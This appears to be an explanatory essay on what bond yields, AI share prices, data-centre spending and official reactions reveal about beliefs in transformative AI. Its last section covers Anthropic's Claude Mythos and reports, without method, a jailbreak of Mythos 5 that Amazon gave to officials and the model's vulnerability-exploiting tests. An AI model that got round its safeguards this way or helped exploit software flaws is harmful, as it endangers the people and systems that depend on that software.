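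Compared with other dates, real rates for periods more than ten years ahead fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release. Taken literally, the formula implies that, if *γ* is 2, each release led investors to cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points (because 2 × 0.049 = 0.098), cut their estimate of *δ* by 0.098 points, or do some of each. Here *δ* has to include the chance of both extinction and abundance so complete that money no longer matters, because a bond would be useless in either case.

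Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 percentage points of yearly growth, or a fall of 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. A chance can't fall below zero, so on the second interpretation the typical investor must have put that chance at about 3% a year or more when ChatGPT came out. Few investors can have held that view in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi themselves describe the implied changes as surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

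The study found that rates fell by about the same amount for every period between 10 and 20 years ahead, which greater uncertainty about growth does not easily explain. Such uncertainty lowers rates because people save more as a precaution. But uncertainty about long-run growth compounds over time, so it should have lowered rates more for the distant future than for the near future.

The bond manager PIMCO found a movement in the same direction with a simpler method. It added up the changes in a long-term real rate on 43 days when laboratories released models. The rate fell by about one percentage point in total on those days, although it rose by about one point over the whole period since January 2023. PIMCO suggests that people who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which is a different motive for precaution from worry about growth as a whole. It also concludes that AI may be good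 for bonds, a conclusion in which it has a financial interest because it earns fees by managing them.

The same result has led to opposite conclusions about what investors believe. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced the first version of the study with "No", because falling yields seemed to mean lower expectations of growth or of extreme outcomes. By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because yields on bonds with no direct link to AI moved at all. The later conclusion is safer because it depends less on the formula, but it is also weaker. A reaction to AI news shows that investors think AI matters to the economy, but not how much or in which direction.

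### Three other reasons for yields to fall

Perhaps the people who hold bonds don't expect to share in the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. If AI makes shareholders rich but bondholders, who live mostly on wages, expect to become 1% poorer each year, then *g* in the formula is −1% for the bondholders. With impatience of 1% and *γ* equal to 1, the interest rate is zero, however fast the economy grows.

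Chow and colleagues considered inequality in 2023 but thought it mattered less. They argued that the rich have the most influence on prices, so their wish to spend more now would still push rates up. This argument holds only if the newly rich trade enough bonds to set the price. Much also depends on the details of a model. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that if people's share of AI's gains depends on their wealth when it arrives, interest rates would rise substantially beforehand.

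The second explanation is a savings glut. Rich households save a larger share of their money than poor ones, so if AI mostly enriches the rich, total savings grow and some of the extra money goes into safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi take this idea from work by the economist Ricardo Caballero. This explanation, unlike the first, doesn't require anyone to become poorer.

Both explanations would be more convincing if releases had visibly made shareholders richer, but neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares clearly moved around the 30 dates. Share prices fluctuate much more than bond yields, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

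A third possibility is that AI makes the American government's debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that tax revenue depends heavily on growth while spending mostly doesn't. By official estimates, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points more slowly each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on programmes such as Medicare and Social Security. Faster growth should raise revenue more than spending, leaving more money to repay bondholders.

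They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and could lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. A note at the end of their article gives about one point for the same case, so the figure is rough. Using the 0.7-point figure, a fall of 0.1 points in yields would need only about 0.014 points of extra growth. This is a much more believable change in expectations than the literal reading of the formula requires, and it is in the direction one would expect after good news about AI. The calculation assumes that Congress wouldn't spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

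Other prices give this explanation little support. If Treasuries had become safer, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it. The gap between the yields on company bonds and Treasuries should also have widened after good AI news, but it didn't. The second test isn't decisive, because the same news might have made companies look safer too.

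None of the three explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad news. The most likely reason is that the "bad" news wasn't very bad. Metaculus also forecasts the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040, which rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good releases and 0.5 points around the 13 bad ones. But this probability was almost always above 95% from the autumn of 2023, so these averages come almost entirely from the first few releases.

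### The opposite result for open models

The choice of models may matter even more than the choice of explanation. Nearly all the models in the first version of the study were closed, meaning that their makers kept control of them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed. Long-term Treasury yields fell about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose about 0.1 percentage points around the typical open one. The change across all 47 was close to zero.

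This is a serious problem for any claim that AI progress as such lowers interest rates, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Open models tend to be less advanced, and more of them come from China, but Björkegren found that neither difference explained the pattern. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later, the split Andrews and Farboodi rely on most. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell after good news, but the result was less significant.

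One possible reason for the difference is that investors expect open models to spread AI's benefits widely and closed models to enrich a few companies. The unequal-gains explanation would then predict roughly what Björkegren found. Open models may also encourage many more firms to borrow for their own computers, which would raise rates. He is cautious about all of this because, in some of his tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. The fall around closed releases and the difference between the two groups were more robust.

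The 2023 argument is much weaker if AI could plausibly push rates either up or down. Suppose investors who don't expect transformative AI would produce low long-term rates 80% of the time. If investors who do expect it would produce them only 5% of the time, as the original argument roughly assumes, the likelihood ratio is 5/80, and low rates would cut the chance that investors expect transformative AI from 50% to about 6%. But if unequal gains, extra saving and safer government debt raise that 5% to 40%, the ratio is 40/80, and the chance falls only to 33%.

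Growth also might not make extra money less valuable. AI might create new things worth paying for, such as an extra decade of healthy life, and even a very rich person would want to save for them. A sensible reply in the discussion of the blog post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* is that most investors who expected a boom would probably still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them afterwards. Low rates therefore remain some evidence that investors don't expect a boom soon.

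### Whether bond traders have a view of AI at all

All these explanations assume that some bond traders are thinking about AI. Mowshowitz (2023), in *On AI and interest rates*, argued that hardly any were. He quoted a commenter, Jim, who said traders had no estimate of the probability of transformative AI, in their heads or in their spreadsheets, so the price couldn't reflect one. Yudkowsky similarly argued that bond prices reflected no view on whether AI would kill everyone, and at most reflected guesses about what other investors would come to believe in the next few years.

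Mowshowitz thought Jim's claim was slightly too strong, since a few investors had acted on their expectations. He had taken out a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021, partly because of AI, though he called the deal absurdly good regardless of AI. He added that many traders at Jane Street knew the arguments about AI, but almost all their trades were too short-term for AI to matter.

The event study makes it hard to maintain the strict version of this objection, that nobody in the bond market paid any attention to AI. If that were true, yields shouldn't move more around model releases than around random dates. But traders could react to a release without estimating when transformative AI will arrive. They might be thinking about next year's inflation, company borrowing or tax revenue. The critics were also writing in January 2023, before all but one of the 30 releases, so they may have been right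 at the time.

A different objection is that nobody profits from correcting the price. A trader who foresees extinction, like the buyer of puts, makes money only if other investors take fright in time. Saving less would barely move rates, because one person's savings are tiny compared with the world's. Many of the largest owners of government bonds, such as banks and pension funds, hold them partly because of regulations, and a pension fund would still have to provide for pensions due in 2050 even if its manager expected extinction before then. If so, long-term rates reflect what ordinary savers expect more than what the best-informed traders know.

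Chow and colleagues answered, much as Cowen did, that prices should move early enough for the trader to profit unless AI takes over very suddenly. They added that someone who borrows now and spends the money benefits even if the market doesn't move, although few lenders would offer a large unsecured loan for decades.

The event study doesn't settle this second dispute. It suggests that traders can move long-term yields within weeks of news about AI, but when a trader buys a bond before a release and sells it a month later, the profit doesn't depend on surviving until 2040. Fear of extinction should also have made yields rise, yet they fell around the releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer. Either investors weren't becoming more afraid, or those who were had too little reason to trade on that fear.

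## AI shares, the DeepSeek fall of January 2025 and herding among investors

Investors who want to bet on AI usually buy shares rather than trade government bonds. Nvidia is an obvious choice because it designs most of the chips that AI developers use. On January 27, 2025, it lost roughly $590 billion of market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Investors seemed to be acting on a specific claim about AI, which can now be checked against almost two years of Nvidia's sales figures.

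### From a training bill to a fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called V3 in late December 2024. It reported that training V3 cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this with estimates of about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1.

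On January 20, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to work through problems step by step. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Anyone could also download R1 and run it.

Most of the market's reaction came a week later. Between the close on Friday, January 24 and the close on Monday, January 27, Nvidia fell 17.0% and an index of chip companies fell 9.1%. Investors apparently reasoned that if a company can train a leading model for a few million dollars, developers will need fewer chips. Other share prices mostly fit this explanation. Meta, which buys chips in enormous numbers, rose 1.9%, and Amazon rose 0.2%. Alphabet and Microsoft also buy chips, but they fell 4.2% and 2.1%, perhaps because DeepSeek competed with models they own or have invested in.

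The delay is harder to explain, because V3's training cost had been public for a month. R1 made the figure more important, since a cheap model threatens chip sales only if it is also good. That explains why investors waited for R1, but not why they waited another week after its release. Taboga says prices moved once outside analyses and figures on R1's popularity had circulated. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American chart. The ranking was odd evidence that demand for chips would fall, because a popular app needs more chips to run and its ranking has nothing to do with the cost of training. But it did show investors that everyone else was about to hear of DeepSeek. Someone who had read the V3 paper in December and thought it harmless might still have sold in January to get out before the others did.

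Chip sales kept growing. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. In November 2026 it reported $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, and forecast about $130 billion for the next (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Cheaper AI seems to have led people to use far more of it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly traffic grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Even traffic to the closed models of the four leading American developers grew almost fortyfold.

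The investors of January 2025 may have acted reasonably. If they thought there was a one-in-four chance that cheap training would destroy two-thirds of Nvidia's value, they should have marked the shares down by about 17%. Nvidia's later success doesn't show that this estimate was wrong. But few of them could check DeepSeek's training bill, which the company had reported itself and analysts later questioned. The fall is therefore good evidence that investors took the claim seriously, but it adds little evidence that the claim was true.

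### Why a share price is hard to interpret

A share is worth its future dividends, discounted because investors want a return for waiting and for taking a risk. If the dividend grows at a steady rate forever, then

price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)

Small changes in any of the three can move the price a long way:

| What investors expect | Dividend next year | Dividend growth | Required return | Price |
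| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI boom | $1.00 | 4% | 8% | $25 |
| An AI boom that raises the company's profits | $1.00 | 5% | 8% | $33 |
| The same boom, with interest rates one point higher | $1.00 | 5% | 9% | $25 |
| The same boom, but rivals take a quarter of the profits | $0.75 | 5% | 8% | $25 |
| No AI boom, with interest rates one point lower | $1.00 | 4% | 7% | $33 |

Someone who saw only a price of $25 couldn't tell whether investors expected a boom. In an appendix to their post on interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it "simply futile" to extract expectations about AI from share prices because of problems like this. One of their readers suggested comparing AI shares with other shares. That would help separate out the effect of interest rates, which affect both, but it wouldn't help establish which companies will end up with the profits.

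AI could also raise the required return by making the future less certain. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that this might add about three percentage points to the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds. In the formula, that would cancel three points of additional dividend growth.

A second Chinese release shows how similar falls in the market can reflect different beliefs. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was close to the best American models. Taboga compares the two reactions:

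| | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | not listed | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times. But Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, much closer to American developers' prices, so investors had no reason to conclude from K3 that AI needed fewer chips. In his view, they learned from it that there was one more serious competitor, which was worst for small companies selling similar models.

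He treats all this as description rather than proof, because company results, a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices that July. The contrast is also weaker than it looks, because Zhipu and MiniMax weren't listed in January 2025 and nobody can know how far their shares would have fallen. The comparison between Nvidia's falls doesn't have that problem, since Nvidia was listed both times.

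### How sensible people come to copy one another

Some investors may have sold Nvidia shares only because others were selling. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models that became the standard explanation of how sensible people end up herding. In both models, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people did but not what they knew.

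Suppose managers at 100 companies are deciding in turn whether to build a data centre, which will pay off only if demand for AI is strong. Strong and weak demand are equally likely at first. Each manager has private evidence, such as a survey of customers, that is right two-thirds of the time. Encouraging evidence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 (two-thirds divided by one-third), and discouraging evidence 1/2. A manager who would otherwise consider the odds even follows their private evidence.

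Demand will in fact be weak, but the first two managers happen to get misleading surveys:

| Manager | Private evidence | Odds of strong demand | Decision | What others learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | encouraging | 2:1 | builds | the evidence was encouraging |
| 2nd | encouraging | 4:1 | builds | the evidence was encouraging |
| 3rd | discouraging | 4:1 × 1/2 = 2:1 | builds | nothing |
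| 4th | discouraging | 4:1 × 1/2 = 2:1 | builds | nothing |
| 100th | discouraging | 4:1 × 1/2 = 2:1 | builds | nothing |

The third manager would build regardless of the survey's result, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position. Economists call this an *information cascade*. All the managers act sensibly, but the results of 98 surveys go unused.

The first two surveys will both be wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3) and both right four times in nine (2/3 × 2/3). Otherwise they disagree and cancel out, and the third manager is in the same position as the first. Cascades are therefore wrong one time in five, however many managers join them. If the 100 managers instead pooled their surveys and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. An outsider who sees 100 new data centres should be 80% confident that demand will be strong,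 the same as after seeing the first two.

A cascade can also end suddenly, even after a long run of confident investment, because little evidence supports it. If someone publishes one more discouraging survey, no more reliable than the others, the odds of strong demand fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next manager with discouraging evidence then faces even odds and doesn't build.

People in laboratories form cascades, although less readily than the theory predicts. In an experiment that Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published in 1997, one urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The players didn't know which urn was in use. Each looked privately at one ball and announced a guess, and those who guessed correctly won money. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses gave later players good reason to ignore their own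 ball.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should*, pooled the data from 13 experiments of this kind. In situations where players would have done better to follow others against their own information, they earned only 53% of what they could have earned, barely more than by guessing at random. The average player followed the others only if the odds that their own information was wrong were above 2:1, when anything above even odds should have been enough. The third manager in the example faces odds of exactly 2:1, so a typical player in that position might go either way. (Weizsäcker estimated how reliable the players' information was instead of using the true figures, which may have made them look more stubborn than they were.)

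This stubbornness loses the players money, but it is good for anyone watching, because their guesses then reveal more of what they privately know.

### Why share prices make copying less attractive

Copying is less attractive in a market where each purchase raises the price. Suppose the managers are instead trading a contract that pays $1 if demand is strong and starts at 50 cents. The first trader has encouraging evidence and buys, so the dealer raises the price to 67 cents. The second also has encouraging evidence and buys, and the price rises to 80 cents. The third has discouraging evidence and, taking account of what the others did, thinks the contract is worth only 67 cents. The third trader therefore sells, and everyone learns that this trader's evidence was discouraging.

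Herding can still happen if prices adjust too slowly. Cipriani and Guarino (2012), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, consider a dealer who doesn't know whether any traders have private information that day or all are trading for other reasons, such as needing cash. If the dealer had raised the price only to 60 cents after the first two purchases, the third trader would have bought despite the discouraging evidence.

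"Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets" estimates how often traders followed others against their own information when trading the shares of one American company, Ashland, in 1995. On days when some traders had new private information, an average of 2% of those traders bought against their own evidence and 4% sold against it. Such trades were much more common on a few days. Herding moved the price by an average of 4% of the share's expected value. The estimates depend on the model, because nobody can observe what traders privately knew, and one company's shares may not be typical. But if Nvidia's shares behaved similarly, such herding could explain only a small part of their 17% fall.

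### What AI spending implies about managers' beliefs

Herding is probably more of a problem in companies' spending on AI than in their share prices. Chips and electricity get more expensive as more companies build data centres, but no dealer adjusts those prices to reflect what each company must have known to decide to build.

Wachter and Wachter treat this spending as a revealed belief. They ask how much more productive AI would have to become for five large companies merely to break even on it. The table shows the companies' total capital spending in billions of dollars, including some that has nothing to do with AI:

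| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) | Implied rise in productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 | 2.0 times |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 | 3.6 times |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 | 2.5 times |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 | 6.1 times |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 | 2.7 times |

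In their model, if AI becomes *m* times as productive, companies will want *m* times as much equipment. They assume that the equipment lasts about four years and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out, so the companies started with about $620 billion of it. Between 2024 and 2027 they must replace a quarter of this in the first year, expand the stock to *m* times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Setting the cost equal to the $2,452 billion that the companies were expected to spend gives

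*m* = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The $2,452 billion figure has a weakness as evidence of belief, because about three-quarters of it was a forecast or an estimate when the paper came out in June 2026. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, and cancelling a plan costs a company much less than writing off a finished data centre.

Competition could also explain much of the spending. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) calls some of it defensive, because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose customers to one that does. *The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions and finds that companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or around three times if customers don't buy much more AI when it gets cheaper. If the $2,452 billion is 1.5 times what the companies would spend without the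 race, the formula gives a productivity rise of 1.9 times. If it is three times as much, the rise is 1.2 times. These figures are rough because the two papers use different models, but they suggest that a race could account for most of the optimism that the spending seems to reveal.

Wachter and Wachter discuss this objection and the possibility of a bubble. They reply that the implied rise is still large when they calculate it for each company separately, as if each expected to be the only survivor. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a company that expected to take over its rivals' customers would want more equipment even if AI became no more productive. Oracle's figure of 6.1 probably reflects a small cloud company trying to become a big one rather than managers who are far more optimistic about AI than Amazon's.

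### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money in the AI boom comes from companies that get it back as sales. Quartz (2026) describes a BIS report on these circular deals, in which chipmakers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers, and the developers commit to buying chips or computing power from them over many years.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The investment and the purchase are parts of one deal, so they are not independent evidence that the chipmaker believes in the developer and the developer believes in the chips. The chipmaker may also be risking much less than $10 billion. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products, so at that margin the chips would cost about $2.5 billion to supply. But if the chipmaker could have sold the same chips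 to someone else, it is giving up the full $10 billion.

Circular deals affect the spending figures too. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on large commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips, and Amazon has invested in both companies. Amazon's spending is therefore partly a bet on two customers whose ability to pay depends in part on money from Amazon and other investors.

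The companies are also borrowing more. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. Their debts and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Some of the borrowing goes through separate legal entities, but the technology companies often guarantee it, so they could still lose a lot of money.

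The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one place was increasingly likely to spread. The Bank knows more than most outsiders about who has lent to whom. But people would blame it much more for missing a crisis than for a false alarm, so it has reason to issue warnings even if it thinks a crash is unlikely. Moreover, the warning is about the financing, which could fail even if the technology does everything its makers promise. Investors in railways lost fortunes before the railways delivered what their makers had promised.

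### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On Tuesday, November 17, Nvidia reported a record quarter, with revenue doubling. These were its first results since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive. On Friday its shares fell 14%, their steepest one-day fall since the DeepSeek episode, according to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026). Reuters had reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, was examining possible accounting issues at the company. Reuters couldn't establish what the issues were, and noted that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. By then the shares had lost about $2.7 trillion in value since their October peak.

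Nvidia's shares dropped another 7.8% on December 4, when the company said it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report and acknowledged weaknesses in its internal controls (Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026)).

Nvidia's share price can fall for reasons other than a loss of confidence in AI. It fell nearly as much on November 20 as it had over DeepSeek, but the news that day was about the company's accounts. The wider figures are affected too, because Nvidia's fall on the Friday alone accounts for about $0.5 trillion of the more than $4 trillion that companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost that week.

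Rising interest rates probably contributed to the falls. In the formula above, November's rise of 0.29 percentage points in the ten-year real rate would cut a $25 share price by about 7%. The Bank of England also found that hedge funds had made the falls larger by reducing their borrowing. A fund that has bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices drop, even if its managers are as confident about AI as they were before.

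### How many independent judgements the spending contains

Four of the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's table increased their spending in 2024, after two years in which the total had hardly changed. They may have been copying one another, since each could see what its rivals had announced. But Cipriani and Guarino point out that investors who act alike may just be responding to the same public news, and the same could be true of these companies, since there was a lot of such news after ChatGPT's release.

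Either way their judgements overlap, and statisticians have a simple formula for how much that weakens the evidence. If *n* judgements tend to be wrong together, with a correlation of *c* between their errors, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five judgements are worth about 1.7. Suppose that one company's spending has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the claim that AI will earn back its cost. Five independent decisions would have a combined ratio of 32 and would raise the probability of the claim from 20% to 89%. The equivalent of 1.7 decisions has a ratio of about 3.2, which raises it to only 44%. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but shared customers, shared suppliers and a shared fear of falling behind all push it up.

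The companies do have some private evidence, because each can see its own customers' orders. That evidence probably affected their decisions most in early 2025. Investors had just decided that the world might need far fewer chips, so any manager with doubts could have justified cutting back. The five companies spent 69% more that year than in 2024. They had committed some of the money before DeepSeek released R1, and they still faced competition. Even so, they were going against fresh public evidence, so their 2025 spending probably reveals more about what they privately knew than the much larger sums they planned for 2026, when all their rivals were spending more too.

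## How officials, banks and rival companies acted on the claims about Claude Mythos

Companies build data centres for many reasons, so their spending is weak evidence about any particular claim. In April 2026 Anthropic made a much narrower claim, about Claude Mythos's skill at finding flaws in software, and officials, banks, investors and rivals reacted within days. Some had used the model, while others knew only what Anthropic had told them.

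### What Anthropic claimed, and why some people doubted it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for instance to crash a machine or take it over. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of serious ones within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

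Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing and intended it to help these organisations find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million of free usage.

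Anthropic couldn't describe most of the flaws without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing even one word of the document produces a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written them down by April. The hash stops Anthropic from inventing the details afterwards, but it doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

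Sceptics suspected that the claims were marketing. Patrick Garrity tracks Anthropic's findings for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he recalls that the launch offered so little evidence that he wondered whether it was an "overhyped marketing campaign". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's strategy "fear-based marketing", according to NeuronFeed. Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, and investors might well pay more for a company whose products seemed too powerful to release. Some critics added that the model might not have been ready, in which case Anthropic gave up nothing by holding it back. They also pointed to a test in which Mythos attacked a copy of Firefox that lacked some of its defences. Mythos succeeded 72% of the time, but only 4.4% of the time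 once Anthropic had removed two bugs.

Holding a model back is a costly signal only if the company could otherwise have sold it. Mythos was probably close to ready for sale, because many partners had already used it for several weeks and Anthropic had set a price for later use. But by June, Anthropic had introduced Fable 5, from a line of models that it developed to offer Mythos-level abilities with safeguards against misuse. Delaying sales by two months was a real cost, but the publicity may have been worth it.

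Anthropic would have been foolish to invent its claims, since Google and Microsoft compete with it and could have contradicted it. The sceptics had a better case that Anthropic was exaggerating the seriousness of the flaws or its lead over rivals.

### The bank chiefs at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of America's largest banks, including Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

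The officials seem to have relied mostly on what Anthropic told them. The company had been discussing the model with the government beforehand, but Bloomberg mentions no government test of it. Three days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out", which suggests they hadn't yet.

A needless meeting would also have wasted little time, because many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. Suppose it would have wasted $1 million of people's time, and that a warning would save the banks $1 billion if the danger was real. Officials should then call the meeting if they think there is more than one chance in a thousand that Anthropic is right. Someone who thought the company was almost certainly exaggerating would still have called the meeting, so the meeting is very weak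 evidence that the company wasn't exaggerating.

Officials are unlikely to have acted on the claims out of favouritism towards Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the administration in court, so officials had little reason to help it advertise.

Other institutions soon followed. The Bank of Canada met that country's main banks on April 10, and the Bank of England was planning something similar. On April 15 a law firm advised its clients to act, in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). It gave two reasons: Anthropic's description of the risk and the urgency of the Treasury meeting. Yet the same memo calls the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection" of Anthropic's talks with the government. If so, a client who treated the meeting as independent support would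 be counting Anthropic twice. (The advice itself was sensible whatever Mythos could do. It covered things like installing security updates faster, and the firm acknowledged that none of it was new.)

### The companies that joined Project Glasswing

Glasswing's partners knew far more about Mythos than the officials did, since many had been running it for weeks before the announcement. But they had little to lose by joining, and they got free usage, early warning of flaws in their own products and a share of the publicity. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also sell protection against hackers, so they gain when customers worry about AI attacks. A company that found Mythos only slightly better than its existing tools might still have joined, but Google and Microsoft seem less likely to have publicly backed a competitor's model after finding it useless.

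Their later conduct is better evidence, because repairing software takes engineers' time and earns little publicity. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. Outsiders can't easily check that figure. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own software without the fixes appearing in Anthropic's public count. Continued use after the free credits ran out would be easier to interpret. Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and a security team would be unlikely to keep paying that for a model that found nothing.

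### Software and security shares

Investors, most of whom had no access to the model, started selling security stocks before Anthropic announced it. On March 27, a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a powerful new model, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto fell about 5% (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). On April 9, two days after the announcement, CrowdStrike fell 7.5%, Palo Alto 3.9% and the security company Zscaler 11.4%, although the wider market rose (CRN, *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*).

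Investors who sell shares needlessly lose money if the price recovers, so they had a stronger reason than the officials to judge the claims correctly. But the falls don't show what investors thought of Mythos, because someone who believed everything Anthropic said could have sold in April and bought in May. An AI that finds flaws might let customers manage without a security company, or it might help attackers and so make everyone need more protection, as the investment bank Stephens suggested in March. Investors seem to have changed their minds about which effect would be larger. Bloomberg's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike rose 64% and Palo Alto 57% in May, the best month on record for each company.

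Investors had other reasons to sell software shares in April. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) mentions a broker's downgrade of Zscaler and renewed worries about private lending. Software shares had also been falling all year and were down nearly 26% by then.

### The export controls of June

On June 12 the US government went much further when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company responded by switching both models off for everyone.

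If the order was needless, it was a very expensive mistake, but Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost, not the officials responsible. The administration may also have acted because of its quarrel with the company. Even if the officials were sincere, the order would be weak evidence about the April model, because it concerned a later version and who could access it.

Amazon's conduct may be more revealing. According to RANE (2026), the order reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report on a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, for Mythos 5. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so it didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word for what these models could do. It had also invested in Anthropic and sold access to Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose if the report alarmed the government. Amazon would probably have stayed quiet about a trivial problem, though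 it might have reported a doubtful one to avoid blame if something went wrong later.

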